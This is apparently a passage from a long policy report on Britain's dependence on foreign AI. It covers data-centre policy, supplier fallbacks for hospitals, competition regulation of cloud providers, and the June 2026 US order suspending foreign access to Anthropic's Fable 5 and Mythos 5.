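The government could still give the signatories a fuller answer. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) promised a "10 Year Plan" and another spending review, which are natural places for a long-term AI strategy. By early December, there was no sign of the separate Sovereign AI Capability Plan that the signatories wanted within 90 days. Money was also tight because higher debt interest had used up some of the government's fiscal headroom.

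### The data-centre deal

The Budget's most ambitious promise on computing capacity involved little public money. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) estimated that Britain would need 6 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity by 2030 to protect its national interest, more than ninety times the 65 megawatts that Nebius plans to have in Britain by 2027.

The covenant offers developers a bargain. The government encourages all data centres to meet five tests, and "strategic" ones must meet them to qualify for extra help:

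1. They pay for the energy costs they create, so that households don't.
2. They agree a plan with the local community for investment in the area.
3. They meet high environmental standards, including limits on wasted electricity, and publish their energy and water use every year.
4. They create jobs and apprenticeships and give priority to British suppliers and technologies.
5. They strengthen Britain's security.

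For the third test, the government expects new data centres to achieve a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or better. That means overheads, mostly cooling, add no more than 30 per cent to the electricity the computers use.

In return, Healey promised faster connections to the electricity grid, but these may not be enough. Koopman (2026), in *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*, reported the next day that projects were stuck in the planning system, where a faster grid connection doesn't help. The tests are partly meant to win over the local residents whose objections can slow planning decisions. In November, Healey said he was ready to back more data centres for sensitive information but wanted to avoid the "free-for-all" that had caused a backlash in the United States, as Corbett (2026) reported in *Healey keen for more UK data centres*.

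Ministers and signatories agree that Britain needs many more data centres, but disagree mainly about who should pay for them. The government expects private companies to build most of them. In the hardware plan, it counted £28bn of confirmed private investment in AI Growth Zones, areas where the state helps data centres get land, power and planning permission. The Treasury has little incentive to build a data centre with taxpayers' money if a foreign company will build one with its own.

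Ministers use public money for things the market supplies poorly, such as research computers, safety testing and first orders for untried chips, and leave the expensive buildings to private investors. This probably best explains why the commitments go no further.

The weakness of this approach is that it does not guarantee British control of the infrastructure. In the covenant, the government worries about relying on "infrastructure located overseas", and a data centre in Wales solves that problem whoever owns it. It would keep sensitive data in the country and might give ministers more options in a global shortage of compute. But it would address only part of what the signatories fear, because if an American hyperscaler ran it, the US government might still be able to order the company to stop serving British customers.

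### Repeated announcements and foreign buyers

The technology site diginomica has objected that ministers announce the same money more than once and that the companies they support may be sold abroad.

The government has announced some of its AI funding more than once. Rachel Reeves announced a £500m commitment to AI startups in March 2026 (Learmouth, 2026, *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute*), and Kendall launched a £500m fund for them a month later. The government included the Edinburgh supercomputer in the 2025 roadmap and mentioned its £750m budget again when it published the hardware plan in June 2026. It had already promised £100m of that plan's £150m for novel chips.

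A government can have good reason to announce the same money as a budget, then a programme and finally a contract, because businesses learn something new each time. The repetition becomes misleading when people add the announcements together. Delay is the more serious problem. In the roadmap, the government said the Edinburgh machine would start operating in 2027, but in June 2026 it had not yet invited bids to build it.

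The second objection concerns the purpose of the spending. Kendall ended her London Tech Week speech with the story of Inmos, a chip company that the Callaghan government supported with £50m in the 1970s. She credited it with starting an industry that led to Graphcore and Arm. Foreign companies later bought all three. The Franco-Italian chipmaker SGS-Thomson acquired Inmos in 1989, and SoftBank acquired Arm in 2016 and Graphcore in 2024.

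Kendall could fairly call Inmos a success anyway, because much of the expertise stayed in Britain. Arm still has its headquarters in Cambridge. In the hardware plan, the government said it wanted to keep valuable work in Britain, wherever the companies doing it had their headquarters. That goal is sensible for jobs and tax revenue, but less reassuring for a defence ministry that wants to know who can withdraw a model or a chip.

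Ministers have some protection. Kendall's answer was to make staying attractive, so that founders would "never have to choose between your ambition and your home". The fund also has options to buy shares in some companies' next funding rounds, including Cosine's, but these do not by themselves let the state stop a sale. For that, ministers would have to use the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which allows them to block takeovers that threaten national security. Blocking a sale may also deter future investors, since investors in startups usually make their money when someone buys the company.

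## Other routes to resilience: fallbacks, alliances and competition

Many people who worry about Britain's dependence on foreign AI would not spend £20bn on infrastructure to reduce it. Some want the country to have options, such as a second supplier or allies to share the cost, rather than make everything itself. Others blame the market power of a few large companies and want the competition regulator to act.

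The first group thinks self-sufficiency is out of reach. In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, Belli (2026) divides a country's AI into eight layers, including energy, connectivity, data, computing capacity and models. He argues that making all of them at home is "a logistical impossibility for most countries". He would rather countries kept enough skill and choice to shape the systems they use, which leaves open how much is enough. In *Locked in*, a November 2026 article, the centre-left think tank IPPR similarly says that governments are investing billions in sovereignty with little clarity about how much control they can achieve.

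### A spare model and a second supplier

In November 2026 the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, published a roadmap that relies more on backups than on self-sufficiency. CETaS wants Britain to develop a medium-sized open-weight model, with a first build in late 2027. It also wants services at risk of a cut-off to have two suppliers from different countries and to rehearse switching between them. Key firms would get protected status.

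A medium-sized model makes sense as a backup because it can run on machines that a group of hospitals could afford to keep in reserve, while the largest models need racks of expensive chips for every running copy. Open weights also help, because nobody can take back the copies that organisations have downloaded. The British model probably wouldn't match the best American ones, and its value as a backup would depend on how far behind it was.

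A first build of the British model in late 2027 would not help an organisation that loses its supplier before then, and it may not be ready for use in a hospital. In the meantime, the fallback would probably have to be foreign, perhaps an open-weight model that has already been released. If that works for a year or more, ministers may reasonably ask what the British model adds. One answer is that foreign developers could stop publishing new weights, and the copies already in Britain would then slowly go out of date.

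A company could meet the September letter's demand for more than one model by using two American ones. CETaS's rule about different countries prevents this, but it would allow an American model with a French fallback, so it doesn't guarantee any work for British suppliers.

The protected status is presumably meant to address a different risk, that a foreign buyer takes over a British firm on which important services have come to depend. Ministers can already block takeovers, but a formal status would let buyers know in advance that a firm was protected, though this might also deter investors.

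CETaS has an institutional interest here because its parent, the Turing Institute, had proposed an open-source British model by July and would be an obvious candidate to build one if ministers paid for it. Cosine might have mixed feelings, since a free British model would compete with Lumen Sovereign unless Cosine won the contract to develop it.

The signatories could fairly point out that the CETaS plan still needs hardware. A downloaded model is useless without machines to run it, and if hundreds of organisations had to switch on the same day, they would need far more than a few spare servers. This supports part of the letter's infrastructure programme, enough of it to run the services that can't wait, but justifying £20bn would require an estimate of how much hardware those services need.

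### How a hospital would switch suppliers

Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 referral letters a day from GPs (all figures in this example are invented). It uses an American model, accessed over the internet, to read each letter and mark the urgent ones. One morning the model becomes unavailable. A nurse takes three minutes to read a letter, so doing the job by hand would take 50 hours a day. That would require about seven spare nurses working full shifts, which the hospital doesn't have.

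It does have a second supplier, a European company whose open-weight model runs on a server in a British data centre. If the hospital has prepared properly, the switch takes minutes:

1. The hospital's software sends every letter to a gateway, a small program that passes it to a model. When the American model fails to answer several times in a row, the gateway alerts an engineer.
2. The engineer checks that the hospital's own network is working and points the gateway at the second model.
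3. The gateway loads a set of instructions written for that model, since wording that works well with one model may work badly with another.
4. Staff receive a notice that they are on the fallback, and nurses start checking the letters about which it is least certain.
5. The gateway resends the letters that arrived during the gap.

The fourth step depends on knowing how often the second model goes wrong. Beforehand, the hospital should run both models on, say, 500 old letters that doctors have already sorted. Suppose 50 of these were urgent, and the American model found 49 and the second model 46. If the hospital gets 100 urgent letters a day, it would miss about two a day with the American model and eight with the second. Eight is too many, so it plans for nurses to check the 200 letters whose classification is least certain, which takes ten hours. That should catch most of the extra misses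 with one or two nurses instead of seven.

Much of the preparation involves things other than the model, such as ensuring that the second supplier can reach the patient records. If the only copy is in a cloud that has cut the hospital off, a working model won't help. Keeping another copy up to date costs money, partly because cloud companies may charge customers egress fees for moving their data out.

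Logins can cause just as much trouble. Cloud companies provide identity and access management software, which checks who each user is and what they may open. If staff log in to everything through the first supplier, losing that supplier could lock them out of the second as well. Hospitals may also run applications on Kubernetes, open-source software that manages programs across many machines. Kubernetes makes applications easier to move in principle, but an application that relies on one cloud company's additional features may need rewriting before it runs on another company's cloud.

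The hospital's fallback also depends on how many others switch at the same time. A supplier with enough spare machines for ten hospitals can sell standby access to forty, as long as breakdowns happen one at a time. If a foreign government orders a cut-off, all forty will need the machines at once. Reserving capacity avoids the queue, but the hospital pays for it even if it never uses the machines.

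Then it has to practise using the fallback. It could send one letter in ten to the second model on ordinary days, to keep the connection working, and switch over completely for a day every few months. Otherwise the fallback may fail because of something as simple as an expired password. A bank would need much the same preparation, but its gateway would also have to switch automatically, because a fraud check on a card payment has to finish almost at once.

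The hospital can do all this without buying British, but it has to check what each supplier depends on. If it rented its European model through an American cloud company, an order to that company could cut off its access to both models.

### Choosing where to depend on others

The Council for Science and Technology wants ministers to work out which dependencies matter before deciding what to build. The council sent its advice in July, before the September letter, and it became public on 19 October.

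The council defines AI sovereignty as having enough influence over the development and use of AI to meet Britain's goals, gain economic and public value from it and stay resilient under pressure. By that definition, Britain could have sovereignty over systems it did not build. The council, as quoted by Koopman, wants the government to identify "where national capability matters, where dependence is acceptable" and where Britain has a real chance of leading.

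It recommends that ministers map the country's AI infrastructure, appoint one official to coordinate investment decisions, and strengthen skills, research and access to data. The official would fill a gap in Burnham's government, which has split these decisions between ministers.

The council also wants public services, including health care and national security, to test British models using time on national supercomputers. It suggests also considering the Turing Institute's open-source model. Meanwhile, Britain would keep its access to the leading foreign systems.

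The trials are a good idea because, unlike a procurement guarantee, they let ministers find out how well a British model performs before promising to buy it. If it sorts referral letters nearly as well as an American one, the hospital may have found its fallback.

The signatories can claim the council's support for a national plan, for British models and, to some extent, for compute, but not for £20bn. Press reports of the advice mention no sum, and the council would start by mapping what Britain has, whereas the signatories have already put a price on the programme.

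The signatories might answer that trials alone won't pay for training a model, and that governments often commission reviews instead of spending money. Both points have some force, but the 90 days that the signatories allow for their own plan would be enough for a first attempt at mapping. Ministers would then have some basis for deciding whether £20bn was too much or too little.

### Allies and bargaining power

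Chatham House wants Britain to share the cost with other countries. Its July comment argued that Britain cannot outbuild the United States or China and should not try, because money is limited, energy is expensive and data centres are unpopular. It recommended enough computing capacity in Britain for "critical inference", which means running models for essential services. Any surplus would go to startups, universities and technology developed with other middle powers.

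Running a finished model for hospitals and power companies should take much less compute than training a frontier model, so this target is probably well below what the signatories have in mind. The gap depends on which services count as critical, and Chatham House gives no figure. If the definition is broad, the target could come close to the letter's programme.

One reason to look to other allies is that closeness to Washington now seems to offer Britain less. The Tech Prosperity Deal, signed during Donald Trump's state visit, came with a headline figure of £150bn in future American investment, but Chatham House notes that the deal is reportedly on hold. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) argues that Britain should help advance cooperation now that other middle powers increasingly see the need for it.

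David Eaves of University College London has argued that NATO members should make their cloud systems work together, so that they can buy jointly and avoid getting stuck with one vendor. Chatham House's July comment backs this and suggests that the Sovereign AI Fund invest in European and Commonwealth open-source projects that no single ally could afford. It points to GOV.UK, whose code friendly governments have copied and adapted, as proof that Britain can build technology for others to share.

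GOV.UK is an encouraging example, but copying a website's code requires very little negotiation. Governments funding a model together would have to agree on who builds it and where the machines go, and each would want contracts for its own companies. An ally could also withdraw or change its terms later. Open weights would reduce that risk, since every country could keep its own copy.

Some of the signatories might benefit from such a scheme. Leonardo, Sopra Steria and Telefónica Tech have continental parent groups and could bid for European work, but Cosine would have to compete with labs from every participating country.

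Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, put more faith in bargaining. They think British companies with special strengths, including the AI infrastructure startups Fractile and OLIX, give the country something to offer the United States and China in return for their AI. They also cite the AI Security Institute, the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. In their view, such access helps national security and growth.

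The institute's access looks less secure than this suggests. According to IPPR, the US government has asked AI labs to withhold new models from it. Britain evidently didn't have enough bargaining power to prevent the request. Young chip companies might eventually give it more, though perhaps not within the signatories' five-year programme.

Chatham House and Carnegie offer more support for the letter's cheaper demands. Cavanaugh and Singer report that some data-centre projects face fifteen-year waits for grid connections, and that industrial electricity costs three times as much in Britain as in America. Chatham House wants the government to find and remove such obstacles across the economy. It expects the returns from cheap AI to depend more on whether Britain's laboratories, factories and power supply can make use of the models than on which models the country can get. The signatories also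 ask for changes to planning and energy policy, although these would help American-owned data centres in Britain as much as British-owned ones.

Their best reply is that alliances and leverage make a cut-off less likely but help little once it has happened. A hospital that has lost access to its AI model needs another one running on computers it can still use. Chatham House partly accepts this, since it asks for critical capacity in Britain.

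### The case against Big Tech

On the day Burnham became prime minister in July, sixteen civil society groups wrote to him about the power of American technology companies. The Balanced Economy Project, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, coordinated the letter. The groups said their request was "not for an anti-tech response, but an anti-monopoly one".

They attribute dependence to the market power of a few companies that have become so dominant that smaller rivals struggle to grow. According to the letter, which ARTICLE 19 signed and published, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) together control more than three-quarters of the British cloud market.

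That share covers cloud services (storage and computing power rented over the internet), not AI models. It still matters for AI because many models run in the same companies' data centres. It also makes the CETaS rule harder to follow. If a hospital's two AI suppliers chose their clouds independently and in line with market shares, there would be a better than even chance that both used Microsoft or Amazon.

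The groups want Burnham to encourage the CMA to use its powers independently, after what they see as government pressure on it to be open to big business. Their sovereignty strategy would rely on fair competition and investment in domestic companies. The NHS would cancel its Federated Data Platform contract with Palantir, an American data-analysis company, as a first step towards buying from British and open suppliers.

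### The regulator's work on cloud services

The CMA closed its investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power and recommended further investigations into their cloud services, according to Slaughter and May's *Cloud “remains central” to CMA’s approach*. In those investigations, the CMA would have decided whether to give the companies strategic market status, which would have let it set rules for how they treat their customers and rivals.

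The CMA's board decided in March 2026 not to open those investigations and instead welcomed voluntary changes. The CMA said in *Actions on cloud and business software* that both companies were taking steps to lower egress fees and make their services work better with others. It expected this to help customers use more than one cloud and so become more resilient. The hospital would benefit directly, since it needs an affordable second copy of its records.

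The board chose to investigate Microsoft's business software, including its office programs, operating systems, databases and security tools. The investigation is relevant to cloud services because the earlier inquiry found that Microsoft's licensing reduced competition in them, as SCL's *CMA launches strategic market status investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* explains. It is also relevant to AI because Microsoft builds AI assistants into programs that people already use at work, and the CMA is looking at whether customers can connect a rival's AI to those programs.

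On 16 October the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for its business software. More than a million British businesses and public bodies use the products (Salvador, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*, 2026). The consultation on the proposal has closed (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026). The investigation began on 14 May and can last at most nine months, so a final decision should come by mid-February 2027. Any rules for Microsoft would come after that.

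The CMA also said in October that Amazon and Microsoft could do more to improve choice in cloud services. On 19 November it asked cloud developers for evidence about Kubernetes and identity and access management (CMA, 2026). The second topic covers the hospital's login problem, but so far the CMA has only sent out a questionnaire about it.

People disagree about whether this is enough. The Washington think tank ITIF (2026) praised the decision not to open a cloud investigation, calling cloud markets "dynamic, growing, and competitive". But a market can grow quickly while existing customers find it hard to leave, and the description fits poorly with the CMA's finding of significant market power. The law firm Macfarlanes noted that the decision had raised questions about whether the regulator was under-using its powers. An IT consultant quoted by Computer Weekly thought Amazon was making the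 changes faster than Microsoft, and such uneven progress is a risk with voluntary commitments.

### Where the campaigners and the signatories part

The campaigners and the September signatories both want a national strategy and want the state to use its contracts to help British suppliers. Easier switching would also make it cheaper to meet the signatories' demand that critical infrastructure not rely on one technology stack. The industry has some sympathy for easier switching too. MLex's *Define digital sovereignty around control, UK industry group says* (2026) reports that the trade body techUK wants procurement rules to support interoperability, so that products from different suppliers work together.

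The signatories and the campaigners disagree about data centres. The signatories want planning and energy policies that help AI firms build them. The campaigners want binding environmental conditions, including renewable power around the clock and a ban on generating electricity from gas on site. They also say data centres should not outcompete housing for water or renewable energy. Some projects that the signatories would like to speed up would presumably fail to meet these conditions, or cost more because of them.

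The campaigners do not ask for anything like £20bn, but their argument suggests a reason to deal with competition before spending that much. A bank that depends on Microsoft for its databases, logins and software licences won't move to a British data centre just because the government helped pay for it. If switching providers stays expensive, public money could pay for capacity that few customers use.

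The signatories have two good replies. The first is that competition policy is slow. More than a year after the CMA finished its cloud investigation, it had imposed no binding rules on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services under its digital markets powers. The second is that more competition wouldn't protect Britain from a decision in Washington if all the competitors were American. The campaigners' plan to buy from British and open suppliers partly addresses this second point, but someone would still have to pay for those suppliers to grow large enough to take over.

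## Whether foreign AI could be cut off, and what that would cost

The US government cut Britain off from some AI in June 2026, which shows that a foreign government can do so. To justify £20bn of British capacity, the signatories also need to show that a cut-off is likely enough and would harm essential services enough, and that cheaper precautions would fail.

### The June withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. At 5.21pm in Washington that Friday (10.21pm in London), the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals using either model. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive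 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The US government's letter gave no details of its security concern. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in playing the problem down, later found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. The head of the US export-control bureau, Kessler, defended the order as based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global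 reported.

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). American organisations got it back first. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the reported technique. British users had been without Fable 5 for eighteen full days when it returned worldwide on 1 July.

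Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout, so a hospital using Opus 4.8 to sort referral letters would have noticed nothing. Hardly any public service can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. The June case is therefore good evidence that a cut-off can happen overnight, but we can learn little from it about how much harm one would do.

### How the order worked

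The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Kessler said such a letter doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Commerce can therefore act quickly, and fewer people can object on behalf of an ally.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identified two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence for specific exports.

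Both grounds are open to challenge. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia and China, whereas the order covered all foreigners. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, because the user receives answers but never the model's parameters. US regulators have previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Officials could reply that a rival can train a copy of a model on enough of its answers, but the same rules don't treat the possibility of reverse-engineering ordinary software as an export.

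These doubts give British buyers little protection. An American court might eventually overturn such an order, but nobody sued over this one until eleven days after it took effect. Legion, a legal AI startup, then sued because its developers in Canada had lost access. A hospital or a bank can't stop work for eleven days while someone else prepares a case.

### What British users and ministers found

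The University of Bristol noted that some British firms had already started building on Fable 5. The models also disappeared from the big cloud platforms, including Amazon's, so buying them through a different company would not have helped.

Other organisations found out when their software stopped working. Mayur Upadhyaya, the chief executive of APIContext, told SC Magazine UK in *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* that he had discussed these failures with the UK head of a major cloud provider. He said companies had set automated tasks to use the latest model, and the tasks stopped when it became unavailable. His account is second-hand and includes no numbers, but the failure is plausible, and companies can easily prevent it by setting their software to fall back on an older model.

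Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying the White House to exempt Britain from the Anthropic ban. A source close to Donald Trump said there was "zero chance" of this (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that the US government had not set out to target Britain. It had reportedly wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether while officials assessed them.

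Narayan said that the most advanced AI in the world had been "cut off for everyone in Britain". This was true, but Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords that Americans had lost access too. The minister added that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release. That cooperation evidently did not earn Britain an exemption.

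### Bans, price rises, outages and delays

A British public service could lose access to AI in at least four ways, only some of which involve a hostile or careless foreign government.

Legal bans can apply to particular people as well as AI models. The US government sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in 2025, and he lost his Microsoft email account. Kimberley Prost, a Canadian judge at the court, has reportedly lost her Google and Amazon accounts. The House of Lords Library describes both cases and includes Microsoft's reply that it never suspended services to the court itself. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free speech online, thinks Trump could "swiftly close down" the UK government in a dispute by switching off American-owned systems. Matthias Bauer of the European Centre for International Political Economy is "highly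 sceptical" that Trump would do this.

Bauer is probably right about a general shutdown, which would go far beyond sanctions on named officials or an order covering two new models. But a shutdown would do very serious harm, because it could cut off access to patient records and staff logins as well as AI. A ban limited to one company's newest model is much more likely, and would do little harm to a service that still had the previous version.

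Suppliers can also withdraw or reprice products for commercial reasons. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic included it in several subscription plans for only a week, for up to half of a customer's usage limit, and then required customers to use credits. That change was small, but a hospital with a ten-year contract should expect several like it, some of them larger. These changes usually do less damage than a sudden ban because the hospital can plan for them, unless leaving the supplier is too expensive. The House of Commons science committee has warned that long contracts and proprietary data formats make it hard for public bodies to switch, and called the government "worryingly comfortable" with the arrangement.

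Sudden loss of foreign AI would most likely come from a technical outage, such as the recent Google Cloud outage that UKAI cited. Most outages are short, but even an hour matters to an ambulance service. A supplier's system that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. If a second supplier is equally reliable and fails independently, both will be down together for about half a minute a year. This no longer holds if they share a cloud, because one fault can then take out both.

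Delays in getting the newest models have become common. Traders Union's *UK banks remain blocked from Mythos AI access* reported that British banks still could not use an earlier Mythos model to test their cyber defences at the end of May, six weeks after the problem first worried the Bank of England. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, blamed political and licensing issues with the US administration. ThreatCluster's *UK Banks Denied Access to Mythos AI Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI then offered nine major British banks its own cyber-security model. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners, though the model later became generally available.

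The AI Security Institute had a similar problem in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it the usual early access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* gives no confirmed reason for this. British officials reportedly feared a wider "protectionist shift", but the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a week earlier.

A hospital can usually wait a few months for a better model. Delay is more dangerous for people who defend banks and government networks, because attackers may get comparable tools first. Singapore's digital ministry made a similar distinction when parliament asked about the June ban, replying that access to frontier models was "helpful for specific use cases", such as advanced research (MDDI, 2026).

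### Whether it could happen again

American companies lose money when their government cuts off foreign customers. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) pointed out during the ban that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on people around the world adopting their best models. Dozens of cyber-security experts, including staff at Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz, asked the US government to restore access. A longer ban on widely used models would have cost American companies far more and provoked stronger opposition.

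These pressures didn't prevent the controls, though they may have helped to end them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described "recurring flip-flopping" in American policy and noted that the ban had covered cyber defenders in partner countries. A buyer who relies on American self-interest therefore also relies on American officials to recognise it quickly.

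When the government lifted the controls, it reserved the right to bring them back if Anthropic broke its promises on security or if circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Tech Policy Press argued that the legal instrument and the precedent mattered more than the dispute over the models. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that restrictions on American models "will happen again". He was also arguing for the institute to build a British model, which he said would cost millions of pounds rather than billions of dollars.

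The next ban might last longer if it affected only foreigners. In June, Americans lost access too, which gave the US government a strong domestic reason to settle the matter. SC Magazine UK reported that Fable 5 came back with a system for verifying nationality, but Anthropic's account doesn't mention one. Other companies may build one anyway. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. If those checks become routine, the US government could bar British users without cutting off Americans.

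British companies would then have more reason to worry about competition. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, warned that frequent blocks would leave British firms that build on American models behind their competitors. That mostly did not happen in June, because their American rivals also lost access to the same models.

One precedent is little evidence of how likely a total cut-off is, but it should change how buyers plan. Before June, a hospital could reasonably treat the sudden loss of a commercial model as a technical problem, likely to last hours. Now it has to plan for a loss that lasts weeks and that no engineer can fix. It can do this by arranging a second supplier and keeping an older model ready, which costs far less than a data centre. The lobby group Startup Coalition called for more spending in *Trump’s Anthropic Kill Switch is the AI Wake Up Call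 Britain Needs*, describing the government's existing funding as "completely the wrong magnitude". But it wanted to keep Britain at the AI frontier, a much more ambitious goal than keeping hospitals running.

### Putting a price on the loss

The available figures on Britain's exposure measure related problems, not the cost of a cut-off. The cloud company Civo reported in 2026 that only 35 per cent of UK organisations fully knew where their data was and who governed it. Civo is British and competes with the large American cloud providers, so it benefits when organisations worry about this. Even if the figure is accurate, an organisation that knows where its data is could still lose access to it.

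Tom Darling, who runs the campaign group The New Contract, cites a larger cost in *Who owns the future?* He writes that the CMA found restrictive licensing overcharges Britain by at least £500m a year, which would come to £2.5bn over the five years of the proposed programme. This is a cost of being locked in to a service that still works, and competition rules could reduce it without any new data centres.

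Suppose the invented hospital that receives 1,000 referral letters a day lost its only AI model for eighteen days, the same length of time that Fable 5 was unavailable. Sorting the letters by hand would take 900 hours of nurses' time. If the hospital couldn't spare the nurses, 18,000 letters would pile up, including about 1,800 urgent ones. The extra staff would cost a modest amount, and the serious harm would come from delayed treatment. With the fallback described earlier, the nurses would need only 180 hours to check the doubtful letters.

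A national estimate would need similar figures for every essential service, and the chance that they all lost access at once. An alternative is to start from the programme's cost of £4bn a year. If its only purpose were to prevent the damage from a broad American ban, and the chance of a ban were 2 per cent a year, the ban would have to cause £200bn of damage for the programme to break even. At 10 per cent, it would have to cause £40bn.

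This simple calculation could be wrong in either direction. The data centres would earn money in years without a cut-off, and some would last longer than five years, so the programme might be worthwhile even if a cut-off did less damage. But the programme would not prevent all the damage, especially in its first years, when much of the capacity would still be under construction. The signatories could make their case much stronger by publishing their own estimates of how likely a cut-off is and how much damage it would do.

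### Which losses domestic capacity would prevent

British capacity is most useful against the least likely loss, a broad ban on American AI.

| Loss | A second supplier | British computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on one American company or model | Helps, even if the second supplier is American | Helps, at much greater cost |
| Ban on all American AI | Helps only if the supplier and its cloud are outside American control | Helps if there is also a model to run on it |
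| Withdrawal or price rise | Helps if switching is cheap | Helps a little, by adding competition |
| Technical outage | Helps if the two suppliers do not share a cloud | Helps only as a backup site |
| Delay in getting the newest model | Sometimes helps, as OpenAI's offer to the banks suggests | Helps only if Britain has a comparable model |

A second supplier therefore deals with most of the more likely losses. Narayan seems to take a similar view. He told Parliament that he saw the problem "less as an issue of dependence on any single country" and more as overreliance on narrow supply chains or single points of failure. On that view, ministers should first make sure each essential service has a working alternative.

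Backup suppliers would still need enough machines to serve everyone who switched at once, and after a ban on all American AI, suppliers in other countries might serve their own customers first. This is the best argument for paying for some capacity in Britain before an emergency, though only enough for essential services. That capacity would also have to be beyond the reach of the government that imposed the ban.

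## What British control of AI would require

Computing capacity beyond the reach of a foreign government is harder to define than it sounds. People who ask for British control of AI may mean any of four things:

- Location: the machines and the data are in Britain.
- Ownership: British shareholders control the supplier.
- Jurisdiction: no foreign government can give the supplier orders.
- Continuity: the service keeps running after a supplier leaves.

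A service can pass one of these tests and fail another. An American company's data centre in Slough, for instance, passes the location test but fails the jurisdiction test because the company is subject to US law.

In February 2026 Narayan defined AI sovereignty to a parliamentary committee as having enough "strategic leverage" to keep access to critical inputs, according to the House of Lords Library. Britain would need to secure enough chips, then to buy from a wider range of suppliers, and "ultimately to build British", which puts ownership last. In *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?*, Turobov (2025) similarly argues that who controls a technology matters more than where it comes from.

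### The layers of an AI service

A hospital that uses AI to sort referral letters needs chips, a data centre, electricity, cloud software, a model, an application and staff. Britain depends on other countries far more for some of these than for others.

Chips are the hardest part to replace. The American company Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and factories in Asia make most of them. Britain has no prospect of owning that whole supply chain, but British companies own the chips they have bought and installed. In practice, control therefore means having enough working chips to carry on if deliveries stop.

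A data centre in Britain can't be moved abroad, and British courts and inspectors have authority over it whoever owns it. British companies such as BT and Nscale are building data centres, as are foreign companies such as Nebius. A foreign owner may run the machines from abroad, so a contract for an essential service should require administrators based in Britain. The contract could also let the state take over the site if the operator stopped work.

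Britain already accepts considerable foreign ownership in its electricity supply. The French state-owned company EDF runs the country's nuclear power stations, and few people worry that the French government will cut off the power, because the stations, their staff and their regulator are all in Britain. A data centre needs a grid connection and backup generators more than it needs a British-owned power company.

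Most cloud software comes from American companies, chiefly Microsoft and Amazon. They and Google sell "sovereign" services in Europe, which guarantee that customers' data will stay in European data centres. In a comment quoted by the House of Lords Library, Nick Roberts of Rackspace Technology, which also sells sovereign cloud services, points out that this guarantee does not determine who runs the infrastructure or who can intervene when something goes wrong.

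Open-source software, whose code anyone can read, change and run, does best on continuity because the hospital can keep using the program and pay someone else to maintain it if the supplier leaves. It is the software Britain could control most easily, though it is not especially British. Amanda Brock, who runs the industry body OpenUK, says that people all over the world write open-source code and that 96 per cent of commercial software depends on it to some extent.

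Britain has few sizeable model developers. Forbes's April 2026 list of the 50 most promising private AI companies included 44 American companies and one British company, Synthesia, which makes AI avatars. Users control a model if they have a copy of its parameters and the right to run it. Turobov would add the ability to inspect it, since a government can't check a system for bias or accuracy without access to its parameters, training data and decision logic. Many open-weight models meet only part of that standard because their developers don't release the training data.

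The application is the program that nurses see. British firms such as Kainos can write such software, but public bodies still buy a lot of it from a few large suppliers. The House of Commons science committee was most concerned about Palantir. A hospital can protect itself fairly cheaply by insisting on a copy of the source code and on data in a format other programs can read.

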